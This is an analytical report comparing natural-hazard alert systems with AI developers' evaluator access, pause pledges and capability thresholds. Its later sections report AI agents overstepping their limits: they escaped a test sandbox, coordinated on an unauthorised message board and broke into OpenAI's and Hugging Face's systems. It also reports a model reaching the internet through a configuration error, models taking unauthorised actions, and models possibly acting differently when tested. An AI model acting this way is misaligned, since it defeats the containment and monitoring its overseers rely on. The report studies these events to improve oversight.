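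But developers give the institutes access voluntarily. It is not publicly clear whether either institute could publish a finding if a developer objected, and a developer that disliked the result could withhold its next model. The public has also sometimes learned what outsiders found from the company whose model was involved. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute, by then renamed CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session, with a success rate of about 50 per cent. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published an account of incidents that two outside testing partners had identified, in which models had gone beyond the limits of a test.

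Nonprofit evaluators negotiate their rights separately in each agreement. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

In September Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. OpenAI followed on November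 16 with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* includes a German translation of METR's statement on redactions for its separate study of Anthropic's research speed.

The rights to publish vary widely:

| Evaluator and subject | What it can publish | What the developer can hold back | Source |
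|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood: OpenAI's monitoring | A broad summary | Sensitive information; the evaluators could not disclose the redactions themselves | Reuters |
| METR: Anthropic's research speed | Its overall conclusions on risk | Any non-public information; METR could state whether this affected its findings | uncutnews.ch |
| METR, embedded: Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Its findings, with no veto | Narrow categories of information; METR can publicly dispute a redaction | Reuters |
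| SecureBio: Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves | Anything | Reuters |
| Apollo: whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company | Two reports, including unfavourable findings | Confidential information; what employees said, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | thezvi |
| Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings on released models | Results for models used only inside OpenAI | thezvi |

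Of these, METR's embedded team at Anthropic comes closest to an independent source of warnings. The restriction on Transluce matters a lot because a new danger is likely to appear first in an unreleased model. Goodfire will also publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

An evaluator also has to publish quickly. METR published its study of Anthropic a week after finishing the work. The summary on OpenAI's monitoring came out more than ten weeks after the researchers left. By then OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using.

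### Access, pay and staff who are afraid to talk

Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The two are similar in the access they give, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change its conduct. METR cannot give such orders. It can publish its findings, however, while American bank examiners generally keep their reports confidential.

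OpenAI's arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams.

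Employees may also choose to keep quiet. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator who depends on interviews will learn less because of that fear.

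Commercial ties raise the same doubt as the advisers' drug company work did in 2010. The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and have run a joint business group since then. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The doubt applies less to nonprofits with their own money, such as METR, which reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

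### Trusting a conclusion without the evidence

Even an evaluator that is otherwise free to write what it wants may have to leave out its best evidence. Anthropic removed most of the details that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. Concern about leaks is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

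Redaction doesn't always remove this much important information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The November report includes a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers at least know where they are relying on METR's judgement, much as WHO's critics could judge its advisers once they knew their names and declared interests.

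A bare conclusion can still be useful. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had doubled the pace of progress, and invited METR to look into the claim. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra, after reading her colleagues' report, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR's report appeared, but it had already conceded part of the point, so METR does not deserve all the credit. Even so, Cotra's conclusion gave investors and officials a second opinion from someone who was not selling shares.

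### From voluntary audits to compulsory ones

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 extends outside checks to more companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and NPR does not report that the auditor may publish without the company's agreement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has presented its four assessments as support for this commitment. But thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the first thing most people would expect an auditor to do.

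A state can raise concerns publicly without the company's permission. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are allegations about events that have already happened, so the suit is of little use as an early warning.

An Illinois law, SB 315, will go further than the accord by requiring annual audits from 2028. A developer will not be able to cancel these audits after a bad result, as it can with a voluntary assessment. Their usefulness as warnings will depend on how much of each audit reaches the public without the developer's approval. A yearly audit is also slow for abilities that may double every few months, so evaluators already inside the company would still have to catch whatever appears between audits.

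## What should happen when the level goes up, and when can it come down?

Even an accurate warning from a trusted source protects people only if someone is required to act on it. At Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand, the alert level rose three weeks before a fatal eruption, but guides kept taking tourists to the island. The 1976 American swine flu programme failed in the opposite way, because one early decision committed the government to a full response that it then found hard to stop.

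### Whakaari, 2019

GNS Science, the institute that monitors New Zealand's volcanoes, raised the alert level for Whakaari (White Island) from 1 to 2 on November 18, 2019. The scale runs from 0 to 5, and 2 is the highest level for a volcano that isn't erupting. Whakaari erupted on December 9 while 47 people were on the island, killing 22 of them and injuring the other 25.

No rule set out what had to happen at level 2, and each organisation involved had some reason to expect another to stop the tours. GNS reported on the state of the volcano, and six days before the eruption it wrote that the current activity posed no direct hazard to visitors. The tour companies decided whether to land. Whakaari Management, the owners' company, licensed the tours and relied on the operators to assess the danger. It also argued in court that WorkSafe, the government's safety regulator, had approved audits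 of the operator White Island Tours, according to Newstalk ZB's *Owners of Whakaari/White Island Andrew, James and Peter Buttle*.

People could also learn little about their own risk from the level. Suppose level 2 meant a 10 per cent chance of an eruption within four weeks, and that an eruption would kill just under half the people present, as this one did. A tourist ashore for one hour would have had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of dying. A guide who spent two hours a day there throughout the four weeks would have had about a 1 in 260 chance. A rule based on the risk to tourists could leave guides in far more danger than most employers would accept.

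WorkSafe prosecuted the owners' company, among others. In *WorkSafe New Zealand v Whakaari Management Limited*, Judge Thomas (2023) convicted the company of breaching the duty of a business that manages or controls a workplace. It had to pay a fine of just over NZ$1 million and NZ$4.8 million in reparation, according to the BBC's *Volcano owners' conviction over deadly eruption thrown out*.

On February 27, 2025, the High Court quashed the conviction. Justice Moore (2025), in *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand*, held that a company that merely grants access to land does not manage or control the tours on it. He also found that the company had done enough even if it had a duty, as the law firm Russell McVeagh's *Whakaari Management Limited has conviction quashed* explains. In his view, the tour operators and others, including GNS, had taken the lead in deciding whether visits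 went ahead. WorkSafe New Zealand said in *WorkSafe's Statement on High Court decision* that it was considering an appeal and that six other convictions stood. One of these was of GNS, over the safety of helicopter pilots it had hired. An independent review in 2021 found that WorkSafe itself had fallen short of good practice in regulating the tours.

The appeal established who had no duty to close the island, but only five years after the eruption. A rule written beforehand could have assigned that duty. For example, it might have barred all landings at level 2 until GNS and the operators had agreed on a maximum risk for guides. Whakaari had been at level 2 before without any deaths, so the operators would have lost weeks of business to false alarms.

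### Ontake, 2014

Mount Ontake in central Japan had a rule that local authorities were to keep hikers away from the crater at level 2. But the volcano was at level 1, labelled "normal", when it erupted just before noon on September 27, 2014, a Saturday in the autumn hiking season. The steam-driven explosion left 58 people dead and five missing, according to Jiji Press' *Victims of Mount Ontake Eruption Remembered 10 Years On* (2024).

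The Japan Meteorological Agency counted 52 volcanic earthquakes on September 10 and 85 the next day. Its criteria listed 50 a day as one sign to consider in raising the alert to level 2, but the daily counts then fell and other signs were weak or absent, so the staff did not raise the level.

A group of 32 injured hikers and relatives of the dead sued the national and prefectural governments for 376 million yen. In July 2022, a district court found that the agency's staff had breached their duty by not examining the data properly. It still rejected the claim, because the authorities might not have closed the summit in time even if the level had gone up. On October 21, 2024, the Tokyo High Court dismissed the families' appeal and overturned the finding of a breach. Jiji Press reports that the judges thought the apparent ground movement was too faint to tell from noise. Under the legal test,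 as summarized by Japan's Ministry of Justice, leaving the level at 1 would have been unlawful only if it was grossly unreasonable given what volcanologists knew at the time.

That test leaves forecasters free to use their judgement, which they need when the evidence is this ambiguous. But it means that a court will seldom correct a level that was too low. In May 2015 the Japan Meteorological Agency made a more useful change by replacing the label "normal" with a reminder that the mountain is an active volcano. Hikers can easily respond to this by carrying a helmet and finding out where the shelters are. The agency also began to publish its criteria for each level, and in May 2025 it revised those for Ontake again in light of recent observations.

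### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza, and laboratories found a swine virus in him and several other recruits. Health officials thought it might resemble the 1918 influenza virus. On March 24 President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate every American. Nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base by then, and nobody did later.

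Vaccination began in October anyway. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December 16, when the government suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, traces the trouble to the choice that officials gave the president in March. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise the officials for "deciding more than had to be decided" by presenting vaccine production and vaccination as a single decision. Manufacturers needed an answer that month, because production had to start in the spring for the vaccine to be ready by autumn, but the decision whether to vaccinate anyone could have waited.

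One adviser, the epidemiologist Russell Alexander, had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus appeared elsewhere. Others replied that influenza travels so fast that the epidemic would have passed through the country before health workers finished vaccinating it. They had a point, because vaccinating a population takes months and each person needs about two weeks to develop protection.

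### Splitting the response into stages

Neustadt and Fineberg's remedy is to separate the decisions, take each one only when it is due, and write down beforehand what evidence would change it. Applied to 1976, with conditions invented for illustration, the plan might have looked like this:

| Stage | Go ahead if | Stop or hold if |
|---|---|---|
| Make the vaccine (spring) | The virus spreads between people at Fort Dix | The vaccine fails its first trials |
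| Prepare clinics (summer) | Trials show that it works | No outbreak elsewhere by the end of the southern winter |
| Vaccinate people most at risk (autumn) | An outbreak occurs outside Fort Dix | Serious side effects exceed a set rate |
| Vaccinate everyone else | The outbreak continues to spread | Most new cases prove mild |

Under such a plan, the programme would have ended in September with a stock of unused vaccine, which would have been much easier to defend than hundreds of cases of a nerve disorder.

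Whether it pays to wait depends on how likely the pandemic is. Suppose making the vaccine costs 1 unit, giving it to everyone costs 2, and doing both at once would prevent a loss of 100 if a pandemic came. Waiting for the first outbreak would lower the loss prevented to 90. If p is the probability of a pandemic, the average gains are:

vaccinate at once: 100p − 3

make it, then wait: 90p − 1 − 2p = 88p − 1

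According to Neustadt and Fineberg, the experts' private estimates of the odds in 1976 ranged from about 2 to 20 per cent. At 2 per cent, vaccinating at once loses 1 unit on average, while waiting gains 0.76. At 20 per cent, vaccinating at once gains 17 and waiting gains 16.6. The two plans break even at about 17 per cent. The experts' disagreement was large enough to change which plan was better, but they never gave the president their numbers.

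### Who ends an alert, and why it takes so long

The body that raised an alert level usually lowers it, and a different official lifts the measures attached to that level. For example, WHO's director-general ends an international health emergency, and each government then decides what to do with its own restrictions.

Criteria for lowering a level tend to be vaguer than those for raising it. The Japan Meteorological Agency's criteria for the volcano Ontake allow it to raise the level to 3 if it expects an eruption to throw large rocks more than a kilometre from the crater, or if the mountain is clearly swelling. Before lowering the level from 4 or 5, forecasters wait until they no longer observe the warning signs and then make an overall judgement about the volcano's activity.

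When no eruption comes, the probability of one falls only gradually. Suppose officials start with a 40 per cent chance of an eruption, about the figure that experts later reconstructed for Guadeloupe in 1976. Suppose also that half of the eruptions that are going to happen come within 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30 days, and so on. After a month without an eruption, the probability is still 25 per cent. It takes about five such months to fall to 2 per cent, the evacuation threshold in the earlier cost-loss example. Better evidence, such as a sharp drop in volcanic gas, can shorten the wait considerably.

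Officials also have personal reasons to delay letting people return. If a mayor lets them back and the volcano erupts, everybody knows she made the decision. Thousands of shopkeepers and farmers bear the cost if she keeps people out a month too long, but nobody can prove the extra month was unnecessary. The fear of lowering an alert too early has some basis, since five of the 194 eruptions in the volcanic audit came after an observatory had lowered its alert.

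An alert is easier to end if it has an expiry date. Japan's earthquake advisories last about a week, after which officials have to justify any extension. An expiry date suits earthquakes because the extra risk after a large one fades fairly predictably, but it makes less sense for a volcano that may stay restless for months.

Sometimes measures can end only when defences have improved. The Japan Meteorological Agency returned Mount Ontake to level 1 in August 2017, but the town of Kiso kept hikers off the summit for another year while workers built shelters. Measures taken in response to AI warnings may usually end this way too.

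### What AI developers promised about pausing

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company instead promised to publish risk reports, get outside reviews of them and set out a roadmap of safety goals.

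Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe if less careful ones carried on (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). This is plausible for a single company, but if two rivals adopt the same exception, each can cite the other's model as a reason not to stop, much as several parties at Whakaari relied on one another. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme that would avoid this by having every developer pause related work when one of them finds a dangerous ability, and resume only after meeting set safety thresholds.

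In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the promise, but argues that people had relied on the promise and will find the next one harder to believe. People disagree about how firm the promise was. From 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Still, a LessWrong commenter thought it would be strange to read "if needed, we will delay" as applying only when competitors also delayed.

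OpenAI's framework still contained such a commitment in August 2026. If a model reached Critical, the company would have to pause development while it worked out further safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

### Which pauses followed a published trigger?

That commitment was triggered on August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. By August 18, some of Astra's training met the new controls and was going ahead, while many other tasks remained on hold.

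The two-week pause that OpenAI announced that day is harder to classify. It covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to both the attack on Hugging Face in July and the early evidence about Astra, but on September 1 OpenAI linked it mainly to the attack. An incident alone doesn't move a model up the framework's scale, which measures ability. The company held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

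In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and they found ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on October 1. The public heard about this only on October 23.

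OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, cites the cancellation as an example of holding a model back when more time is needed to meet the company's safety standards. The decision fits the framework's general rule that a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards before release. But OpenAI had not published a figure for how often a model may overstep its limits, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the test results.

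Anthropic no longer had a firm pledge to pause, but it held back work twice. In the summer it stopped some training for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. On November 30 its chief executive, Amodei, announced further voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, although no incident had prompted this, and was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work.

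| Step in 2026 | What set it off | Published trigger? | Ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra (August 7) | It could not rule out Critical | Yes | In stages, as work met the new controls |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Hugging Face attack; evidence about Astra | Partly | Yes; largest run restarted August 28 |
| OpenAI pauses training for 11 days | A model reached the internet | No | Yes, October 1 |
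| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behaviour in tests | No published figure | Still held back on November 18 |
| Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models | No | Yes |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Voluntary decision | No | Due in January |

Only the first step clearly followed a published trigger. The companies' written commitments were a poor guide to their conduct, since Anthropic delayed more than its policy required and OpenAI paused less than a strict reading of its framework would suggest. Improvised pauses may still protect people just as well, but nobody outside the company can tell in advance what would cause one or check whether it came too late. Outsiders have the same problem with when a pause ends. Anthropic may extend its delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Amodei, quoted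 in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), but only Anthropic can judge whether it is satisfied.

OpenAI's new monitoring procedure is a better example of a trigger. When its automated system detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the model's work. At Whakaari, by contrast, tours continued when the danger was in doubt. The procedure is practical because stopping one task for an hour causes little disruption.

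OpenAI now also requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before public release. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help research later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both policies resemble Neustadt and Fineberg's stages. To fully adopt Neustadt and Fineberg's remedy, the companies would also have to state what result would keep a model from moving to the next stage.

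### Why AI levels rarely fall

Volcano and epidemic alerts can come down after a quiet period, but waiting would not lower an AI capability rating. Volcanic unrest subsides when the magma stops rising, and an epidemic runs out of people to infect. A model that can break into well-protected networks today will still be able to do so next year, and its successor will probably be better at it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, High, and rated its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical in November 2026.

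Better defences could bring a model below the Critical level even if the model itself stayed the same, because that level depends on its ability to break into well-protected systems. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that the company gave the maintainers of the Linux operating system 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. If software makers repair flaws like these faster than the model finds new ones, a later test might show that it can no longer break in. But attackers may have obtained a stronger model by then, in which case the older model's lower rating would give little reassurance.

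Biological defences are slower to build. Vaccines take months to make, and every company that sells made-to-order DNA would have to screen its customers to stop attackers from buying DNA this way.

A level can also come down because it was set too high. A precautionary classification is meant to last only until a better test shows the model is below the threshold. But a developer has little reason to pay for that test, because by the time it is ready the developer is usually selling a newer model that needs the safeguards anyway. The gradual release of GPT-2 in 2019 is one of the few examples of an AI developer lifting a precaution after watching for misuse.

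Uplift studies compare a model with the other tools people have, so if somebody publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download, the first model's measured uplift falls to almost nothing. Its developer could then justify removing the safeguards, even though the world has become more dangerous. A developer that lowers a level should therefore say whether its model became less dangerous, defences improved, or the alternatives became more dangerous.

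Lifting restrictions in stages is safer than lifting them all at once. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access to all approved customers over the following weeks. It can still withdraw access if someone misuses the model, which it could not do if it had published the weights.

### Loosening a threshold because it is expensive

If a level never falls by itself, the company pays for the safeguards for as long as it uses the model. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Delay also puts a company at a disadvantage. Mathur reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Investors may worry less than executives expect. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*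 (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

The easiest way to end such burdens is to change the level's definition. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered some threats from the company's own employees. By July 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy, five of them that year. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

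An organization can revise its alert criteria often without loosening them. The Japan Meteorological Agency revises its volcanic criteria when it learns something new, and an AI developer would be irresponsible to keep a threshold it knew was badly worded. But a developer, unlike the agency, can lose sales when the level goes up, so its revisions need stronger checks.

When a company rewords a threshold, one check is to apply the old and new versions side by side for a while. Suppose a company measured a 2.2-fold acceleration of research and raised its threshold from twofold to threefold. A report using both thresholds would show that its models had crossed the old one. Anthropic already does something similar for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original text and target date of each goal that the company has completed or substantially changed.

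Someone with no financial stake in the decision could also approve the change. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, has been able since April 2026 to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The company could give the trust a veto over any change that would move an existing model below a threshold.

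## Where does the comparison between natural hazards and AI break down?

Unlike volcanic unrest, which eventually subsides, an AI model's abilities persist. Several other differences each weaken a particular lesson that AI developers could take from hazard agencies.

### Warnings that change the hazard

A tsunami warning does not affect the wave, so a warning agency can gain time only by working faster. An AI developer can also gain time by slowing the hazard, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its work on Astra. Pandemics lie in between, because people who stay at home after a warning slow the virus, but no government can postpone an outbreak the way a company can postpone a product.

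The tsunami agencies' lesson that lead time is fixed is therefore too pessimistic for AI, at least for a developer's own model. But a pause gains time only until somebody else builds an equally capable model. If the leading company pauses for six months and its nearest rival is three months behind, the pause delays the first dangerous model by only three months.

Warning the public about an AI capability may shorten the time before rivals develop it too. A rival who reads that a model can find flaws in every major operating system learns that this is possible, and perhaps which methods to try. If that saves the rival a month, a pause that would have gained three months gains only two. The size of this effect is unclear, and rivals would often learn the same thing when the company released the model. Still, it is a reason for a developer to publish what its model can do, and what others should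 do about it, without explaining how it trained the model.

### No record to count

Earthquake and volcano forecasters can count past events, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that the most severe thresholds describe.

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. If the probability of a catastrophe is p each year, the chance of three years in a row without one is (1 − p)³, which is 5 per cent when p is 63 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, three such years therefore rule out only yearly probabilities above 63 per cent and are compatible with any lower figure, including one in a million. AI models also change so quickly that most of this short record concerns systems that developers have since replaced.

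Expert judgement does not fill the gap. Mengesha and colleagues note that experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. They also note that Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials rate as less likely than once in 100,000 years. Officials can hardly apply the probability threshold to a danger whose likelihood nobody can estimate.

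This weakens the cost-loss rule more than any other lesson. Suppose a precaution is worth taking once the probability of harm passes 0.1 per cent. If one group of experts estimates 0.01 per cent and another estimates 10 per cent, whether to take the precaution depends on whose estimate is used. The rule remains useful for more frequent harms, such as computer fraud, where there are past cases to count.

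### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Experts also disagree about how capable a model has to be before it is dangerous. Experiments designed with climate negotiations in mind suggest that such disagreement can stop rivals from cooperating.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a larger sum. Before buying chips, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

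In two of the four versions, the students knew the threshold was 150 chips, which a group could reach if each member spent €6. In the other two, a spinning wheel picked the threshold after everybody had bought their chips, and any value from 100 to 200 was equally likely.

| Threshold | Loss per student | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
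| 150 | €10–20, unknown | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100–200, unknown | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100–200, unknown | €10–20, unknown | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation. Students who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets on average than those who did, but between 75 and 82 per cent of them then contributed less than they had pledged, compared with 2 per cent of those who knew it.

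The incentives explain why. When everybody knows the threshold is 150 and the group is about to reach it exactly, a student who withholds five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range raises the chance of safety by only one percentage point. An expensive chip costs €1, but the buyer gets back only €0.15 from the added safety plus the €0.05 payment. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten members together, so each member does better by leaving the buying to others, even though the group gains if everybody buys.

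The same calculation predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the possible thresholds span R chips, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only when

15 / R + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that R can be at most about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction. With a threshold between 145 and 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. With a threshold between 140 and 160, no group escaped. Ten more chips of uncertainty were enough to end cooperation.

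A later warning can repair only some of the damage. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a similar game over ten rounds and gave some groups a narrower range for the threshold halfway through. A range within 10 per cent of the threshold's expected value helped groups avoid the loss, though not reliably, and a range within 30 per cent did not help.

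The same team then tested how 750 people responded to bad news. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell told some groups halfway through that they would need about 150 tokens instead of about 100. People contributed more, but only 28 to 36 per cent of these groups reached 150, compared with 28 per cent of the groups that had faced a high, uncertain threshold from the start.

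In the AI version of this game, the players are rival developers and an expensive chip represents a costly precaution, such as delaying a model. A rough warning is still useful to a family because they can walk uphill whether or not the neighbours do. A developer's delay achieves much less if its rivals carry on. Early, imprecise triggers, which the volcanic record supports, therefore suit precautions that a company can take alone, but competitors are much less likely to hold back together in response to them.

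The 2012 experiment found no collapse in cooperation when the consequences were uncertain, although Mengesha, who applies the experiment to AI, writes that this uncertainty also causes one. The finding is mildly encouraging because it suggests that AI developers, who disagree a good deal about how bad a disaster would be, could still cooperate if they agreed on where the danger starts.

Experiments with students playing for a few euros are weak evidence about companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Unlike the students, a developer could win customers by letting the group down, which suggests that cooperation between developers would be harder. But there are only a few leading developers, and they deal with one another for years, which may make cooperation easier.

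Barrett and Dannenberg recommend relying on penalties instead of fear of crossing the threshold. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that don't join. A government could similarly pick a precise test score, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and penalise any developer whose model exceeds it without safeguards. Even if nobody knew exactly where the danger started, developers would know which score triggered the penalty.

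### Tests that cause harm

Volcano observatories with more kinds of instruments gave better alerts. Monitoring a volcano does not trigger an eruption, but testing an AI system can sometimes cause harm.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got around those controls and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI describes this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

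The models were running as agents, copies that work through tasks on their own. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that 1,200 agents communicated with one another and 700 took part in the attack.

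*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board about six weeks before the break-in, and had also noticed agents going online without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI noticed on July 19, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Stopping a test takes minutes and the alert came two weeks before the break-in, but the activity continued after the warning, as it did at Whakaari.

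Testing an AI model can itself be dangerous, so the lesson that more measurement is better needs a qualification for AI. A laboratory that studies live viruses is a closer parallel than an observatory, because it can release what it studies. It therefore chooses its containment before opening a sample. An AI developer could do the same by assuming, until the results are in, that a new model has the ability being tested for. Unlike a volcano, a model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

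### Abilities that spread

Authorities can close a volcanic island and the volcano will stay there, but a dangerous AI ability spreads beyond the first developer because others catch up and some of them publish their models' weights. AISI calls the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible when the weights of a model with dangerous abilities are published.

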